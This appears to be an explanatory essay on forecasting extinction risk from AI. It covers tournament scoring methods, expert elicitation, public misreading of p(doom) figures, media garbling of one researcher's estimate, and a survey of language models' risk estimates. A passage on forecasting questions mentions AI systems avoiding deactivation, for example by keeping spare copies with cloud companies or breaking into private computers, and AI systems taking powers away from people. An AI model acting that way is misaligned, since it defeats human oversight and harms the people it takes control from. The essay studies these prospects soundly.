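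Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that the average difference was about 15%, which is very small compared with the disagreements about AI.

In the extinction tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, these low estimates deserve extra weight.

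As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' higher scores call for caution because they came from predicting other superforecasters. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They belong to a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may reflect how well they know each other's views. If they share a mistaken belief about AI, reciprocal scoring will reward it.

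### Cooke's weights

An alternative is to weight experts by their record on questions that do have answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind, and analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert first answers test questions from her field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high value. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

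On 20 such questions, a well calibrated expert should find about one answer below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. He multiplies it by a score for how informative the expert's ranges are, because very wide ranges are easy to get right but tell us little. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

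In this invented example, expert B gives narrower ranges than expert A, but six of the 20 answers fall outside them.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Share of the weight | 82% | 18% |

If A then gives some disaster a 2% chance and B gives it 10%, the combined estimate is 0.82 × 2% + 0.18 × 10%, or about 3.4%. A simple average would be 6%. Most of the difference comes from four extra answers outside B's ranges, so overconfidence sharply lowers a forecaster's weight under this method.

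Unlike reciprocal scoring, Cooke's method can expose an error that a whole group shares, provided the test questions touch on it. Everyone would then score badly, and the analyst would know not to trust any of them. But the test questions have to resemble the question being forecast. An engineer's record on pipe failures in existing reactors is relevant to pipe failures in a new reactor. Any test questions for extinction from AI would be rather distant from it.

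In the tournament, weights based on the four AI results would favour the AI experts and pull a combined estimate of extinction towards 3%, whereas weights based on all 38 questions would treat the two groups about equally. An analyst can't test which weights are better because there are no resolved forecasts of extinction to compare them against.

### Questions that would change people's minds

Forecasters might agree on what evidence would settle the dispute, even if their records can't. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree branches on whether each event happens and gives the expert's new estimate on every branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters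 said how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimates if it did or didn't happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction. A question about a shocking event scores low if she thinks the event will almost certainly not happen. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether AI causes extinction.

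The best question from the interviews, which scored 6.34%, was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffective response. The best one resolving by 2030 scored 3.55%. It was whether AI systems will take important powers away from people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

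People can find better questions by looking for them, but even the best would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The comparison also rests on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities. The scores measure how much forecasters say they would change their minds, and someone who promises to raise her estimate after a disaster may find reasons not to when it happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar approach with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, debated online and talked by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

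The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

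Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so haste and misunderstanding are less plausible explanations for their disagreement than they were in the tournament. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether, by 2030, tests by the organisation now called METR would find AI systems that can act independently in dangerous ways, such as avoiding deactivation outside a controlled setting. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A reader noted that the wording left it unclear whether keeping spare copies with several cloud companies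 would count as avoiding deactivation, or whether an AI system would have to break into secure private computers.

A little arithmetic shows why such questions close so little of the gap. The institute gives two illustrations of an informative question. In one, a concerned person at 25% would fall to 6.2% if some event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. In the other, a sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.4% or fall to 0.4%. Each thinks the event has a 20% chance. If both illustrations concerned the same event, the gap of 24 points would shrink to about 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. The average is

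0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24

which is no change at all. This holds for any question on which two people agree about the odds, because each of them expects her own estimate to stay the same on average. A question can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree about its answer. The tournament's most and least worried participants made quite similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions about AI, so most of what happens by 2030 will probably not reconcile them.

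The two groups of 11 disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". These responses suggest that some of the dispute is about how soon disaster might come and how complete it would be, and that people on both sides might support some of the same precautions.

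### Forecasting smaller harms

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), the 2026 project in which AI systems forecast harms of increasing size, might connect forecasts of extinction to events that people will be able to observe. Harford reports that its AI forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The tournament's superforecasters put it at 3.85% in 2022, so if both projects set the same threshold for a catastrophe, the AI systems' estimate is more than twice as high.

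The smaller harms could provide evidence that benchmark scores can't, because they at least involve AI hurting people. If forecasts for the smallest harms, such as the loss of a billion pounds, prove accurate over several years, readers will have some reason to trust the forecasts for a thousand deaths. That reason weakens as the harms get larger. A thousand people might die because a criminal misused an AI system or a hospital relied on a faulty one, whereas killing everyone would probably require a system that people could no longer control.

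Human forecasts also suggest that small and large harms are different subjects. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. In the tournament, superforecasters had given much lower estimates of extinction risk than experts had. Those low estimates don't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

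The AIRO forecasts also depend on how well AI systems forecast, and not everyone agrees with Alexander that these systems now match the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems. The AI systems' record is mostly on short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

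Alexander adds that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A government that wants to know how much a safety law would reduce the risk needs this kind of forecast.

AI systems can at least answer thousands of forecasting questions without dropping out, so researchers could measure their skill with far less distortion from luck than they could for the tournament's participants.

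### What the world will learn in 2030

Many of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030. Observers will learn almost nothing from the forecasts of extinction by that year, because the experts put the chance of survival at 99.98% and the superforecasters put it at 99.9999%. Some other questions won't show which group is more accurate either. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

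A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the odds favouring the experts' view of AI timelines over the superforecasters' would be multiplied by nine, whereas if he doesn't, they would barely change, being multiplied by 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92. The result also depends on how Bostrom uses the disputed term "AGI".

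Other questions cover AI's effects on the economy, including American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These should show whether the experts' better forecasts of test scores extend to practical effects, which forecasters have often predicted too early. Answers about solar power, hydrogen and carbon capture will show whether participants still expect too much of climate technology.

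The METR question, the question about AI systems taking powers away from people, and the Delphi panel's forecasts of 24 kinds of AI catastrophe also resolve by 2030. Researchers can then check whether people change their estimates of extinction risk by as much as they said they would, which no accuracy score measures. If a sceptic said in 2023 that a certain result would triple her estimate, but she sees that result in 2030 and doesn't change her estimate, she will need to explain why.

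## How audiences understand experts' risk estimates

Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, but people began to act on it within days. Whether experts should publish such figures depends partly on how listeners understand them. Sherman Kent thought numbers would stop readers from misunderstanding experts. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues, much as Gold does, that a p(doom) sounds scientific when only the speaker's reputation supports it. Psychologists have tested parts of both claims, mostly using climate forecasts and official statistics.

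### How readers interpret "very unlikely"

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report that used terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Many answers fell outside the IPCC's ranges for those terms, usually because they were too close to 50%. Volunteers who could see the IPCC's conversion table still made this mistake. Volunteers did better when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

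A later study of the American public also linked readers' understanding of the terms to their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Budescu and colleagues (2014) then repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same pattern, so it isn't specific to English.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) measured how much numerical ranges help people interpret the probability words in the American intelligence scale. They divided 924 people into four groups. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges when people saw only the words, and 66% did when the range followed the word in brackets. Letting people open the full table in a new window, or see the range by hovering over the word, made no substantial difference.

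If a panel of experts called extinction from AI "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 10%, many readers would probably think the chance was higher. A table of definitions in an annex wouldn't help much. Kent was right that numbers reduce misreading, but even when the sentence included the numerical range, a third of the interpretations were wrong.

### Khan's 15%

A listener can also hear a number correctly but misjudge how serious the risk is. In November 2023, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% on The New York Times podcast Hard Fork and presented it as an optimist's view (*Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition*).

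Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts. They would call someone a techno-optimist only at roughly 0.015%, about a thousand times lower than 15%. A 15% chance is slightly less than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. It is also higher than the 10% that alarmed many people in 2026, though Hubinger said "more than" 10% and set a time limit.

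Narayanan and Kapoor think that people without much training in statistics sort very small and very large numbers into rough categories, such as "insignificant". Khan may have thought of 15% mainly as much less than half. One remark in an interview can't show how common the problem is, but it does show a limit of the experiments on verbal scales, which test whether readers can recover the intended number, not whether they know what to do with it. Hinton tries to help people with this by using the comparison of a car that has a 10% chance of overturning.

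### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Experts may leave out their doubts for fear that people will stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a plain figure, for example that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Others also read that the true fall could be anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000, or that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

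People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. The vague verbal warning caused most of the fall, while a numerical range had little effect. These results suggest that an expert could write "My best guess is 10%, and I could defend anything from 2% to 30%" without losing much trust.

Unlike an unemployment figure, a p(doom) isn't backed by a survey or a statistics office. The public also hears AI experts contradict one another, which may do more damage than an expert admitting her own doubts. A 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts often had negative effects on audiences, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually had neutral or positive effects. An expert who states her own range carefully can still lose her audience's trust when another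 expert dismisses her estimate.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Shendruk and other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

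Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best available evidence on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from other topics, and they count against the simple version of it. But they measured what individuals said shortly after reading a few headlines. Extinction could still displace other topics in newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time, without changing what any reader cares about. The experiments also compared topics rather than ways of expressing a probability, so they don't show whether "more than 10%" frightens people more than "could kill us all".

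### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Experiments control exactly what participants read, but most people learned of Hubinger's estimate second-hand. CBS News and Financial Express kept his ten-year period, and the headline *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?* restated it as a date. Several other accounts gave an earlier deadline of 2030.

Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's post, which gives an estimate for the next decade, but a few lines later describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the right period in the article but says "this decade" in the summary above it. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* opens with three researchers warning of extinction by 2030, and only later reports that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade.

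The confusion most likely comes from Coxon's post, which said that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". That phrase closely resembles "within the next decade", but the deadlines are almost six years apart. The headline of Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) combines Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's words, "Could kill all humans!" Coxon's post also seems to have reached many more people. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* counted 164.8 million views of it. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* cites a BBC figure of more than 10 million for Hubinger's post, though the counts may come from different days.

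The new date makes the forecast much more alarming. If Hubinger had said exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after his post, would be

1 − 0.90^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

"10% by 2030" therefore more than doubles the risk over that period. Hubinger is mainly worried about future systems, so his own figure for 2030 could be well below 4.4%. The error may also count against him unfairly, because in January 2031 people who remember the altered version will think his forecast has expired, when it still has more than five and a half years to run.

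Other accounts credited the forecast to someone else. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credits it to Coxon, who gave no probability. The Irish Times attributed it to a "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic, and also used the 2030 deadline to calculate that humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 are almost 90%.

Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, wrote on 10 September that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had just resigned and had said there was a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction (Khanna, 2026). He mixed up two people, Coxon, who resigned, and Hubinger, who gave the number and did not resign. He also left out the "more than" and the time limit in Hubinger's estimate. He then listed five things he said the government must do, including setting up a federal agency for AI and introducing criminal penalties for releasing uncertified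 models.

The combined story is more persuasive than either original because it describes a senior safety official who resigned over a risk he had put a number on. Khanna's proposals may be good regardless of who said 10%, and nothing in his post depends on the exact figure. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

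These accounts illustrate what can go wrong but don't show how often it does. Experts could still guard against such mistakes by giving a date ("by September 2036") and putting important qualifications next to the number. Wintle's readers benefited from a range when it was in the sentence, but mostly didn't when they had to click to see it. Hubinger said in a follow-up post that current models pose a low risk, so many people who saw the first post will have missed this.

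### Who speaks in public

Even an accurate report passes on the view of someone who chose to speak. A researcher with no firm opinion about extinction has little reason to announce one, and a journalist has little reason to quote her. Shendruk lists the figures of five well-known people:

- Sam Altman, more than 0%
- Dario Amodei, 10–25%
- Elon Musk, 10–30%
- Dan Hendrycks, more than 80%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, more than 95%

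Nobody on the list gives a definite figure below 10%. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, a quarter of the researchers' answers were at or below 1%, and only about a quarter were at or above 25%. Non-response may have biased the survey, but it did invite researchers who had never spoken publicly about the subject.

A small difference in willingness to speak out can greatly change the mix of views the public hears. Suppose 250 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the risk at 25% or more. If one in ten of them speaks out, and one in fifty of the other 750 does, the public hears from 25 very worried researchers and 15 others, so the very worried make up more than 60% of those heard but only a quarter of the field.

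If the least worried researchers are as outspoken as the most worried, the public hears 25 people from each extreme and only ten from the middle. The field will then seem split into two camps, although half of the researchers belong to neither.

Employees may also keep quiet to protect their jobs, or because a public warning could reduce the value of their shares. Winnerman (2026) writes in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that Coxon gave up stock options in a company expected to go public soon. If so, this is good evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence that he was right. It also suggests that some colleagues who share his fears have too much to lose by leaving.

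Warnings can also be good for business. International Business Times reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before AI companies sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times mentions a suspicion that the largest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors. These motives would encourage warnings, while fear for a job or the share price would discourage them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so listeners can't correct for them by adjusting every public estimate in the same direction.

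### Ten experts and one source

When several experts agree, listeners tend to treat each one as separate evidence. In four experiments by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019), participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports supporting it relied on a single original source as when the reports relied on several independent ones. Participants made this mistake even right after saying that independent sources were more believable.

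Suppose ten experts predict when AI will reach some milestone, and all start from the same published report. The report's date is typically wrong by ten years. Each expert adjusts that date using her own judgement, which typically adds an unrelated error of three years.

| Who makes the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One expert | √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 years |
| Average of the ten experts | √(10² + 3²/10) ≈ 10.0 years |
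| Average of ten experts with equally large but unrelated errors | 10.4/√10 ≈ 3.3 years |

Averaging the ten experts' dates removes most of their individual errors but none of the error they share from the report. Together, the ten provide about as much information as 1.08 independent experts. Their agreement will also seem impressive, since their dates typically differ from their average by only about three years. But that spread gives no information about the shared error, and the average is typically ten years out.

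Real experts usually share some of their sources and not others. If r is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), then N equally reliable experts are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | What 10 experts are worth | What 241 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 241 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
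| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 231 more experts to the first ten improves the average estimate less than adding one expert whose errors are independent of theirs. Nobody can calculate this correlation for estimates of extinction risk, because that would require knowing the experts' errors. But AI researchers probably share too many employers and sources for their correlation to be as low as those near the top of the table.

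Experts who rely on the same source can still add evidence. If ten people each check a report's reasoning and would have pointed out any mistake they found, their agreement is better evidence than the report alone. Listeners therefore need to know whether an expert has checked an estimate or only repeated it.

### When 241 language models say 10%

The 241 experts in the last column of the table above are language models from 33 developers, which Kauk (2026) surveyed for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In November 2026 he asked them the general question about extinction or disempowerment from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

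| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Averaging five answers makes the models look more alike than they are. The variation between runs that Kauk reports implies a standard deviation of roughly 6 points for single answers, which is still only about a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

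Kauk says the 241 models' answers "are not independent judgments" and probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls, and the developers' choices in alignment. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 experts, which would suggest that the question was nearly settled. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. The others may also depend on published estimates, since a model can reproduce a common figure without citing it.

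The models' median estimate of 10% lies between the researchers' median and mean, so the models didn't simply copy the best-known survey result. More expensive models also tended to produce higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. If the more expensive models are more capable, their estimates might reflect something beyond published opinion, but price is a poor measure of capability, and these models may also differ in their training.

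Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones. The standard deviation of their estimates was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date, while the typical estimate hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something similar for human forecasters. They expected people to start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly, so the range of estimates might narrow without new evidence.

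Chatbots may repeat published risk estimates from their training data. A person who reads that an Anthropic researcher said 10%, then gets about 10% from each of three chatbots, could easily mistake these for four independent estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give such answers when developers leave published estimates out of their training. Unless the models still do, the chatbots' answers should add very little to the person's confidence in the 10%.
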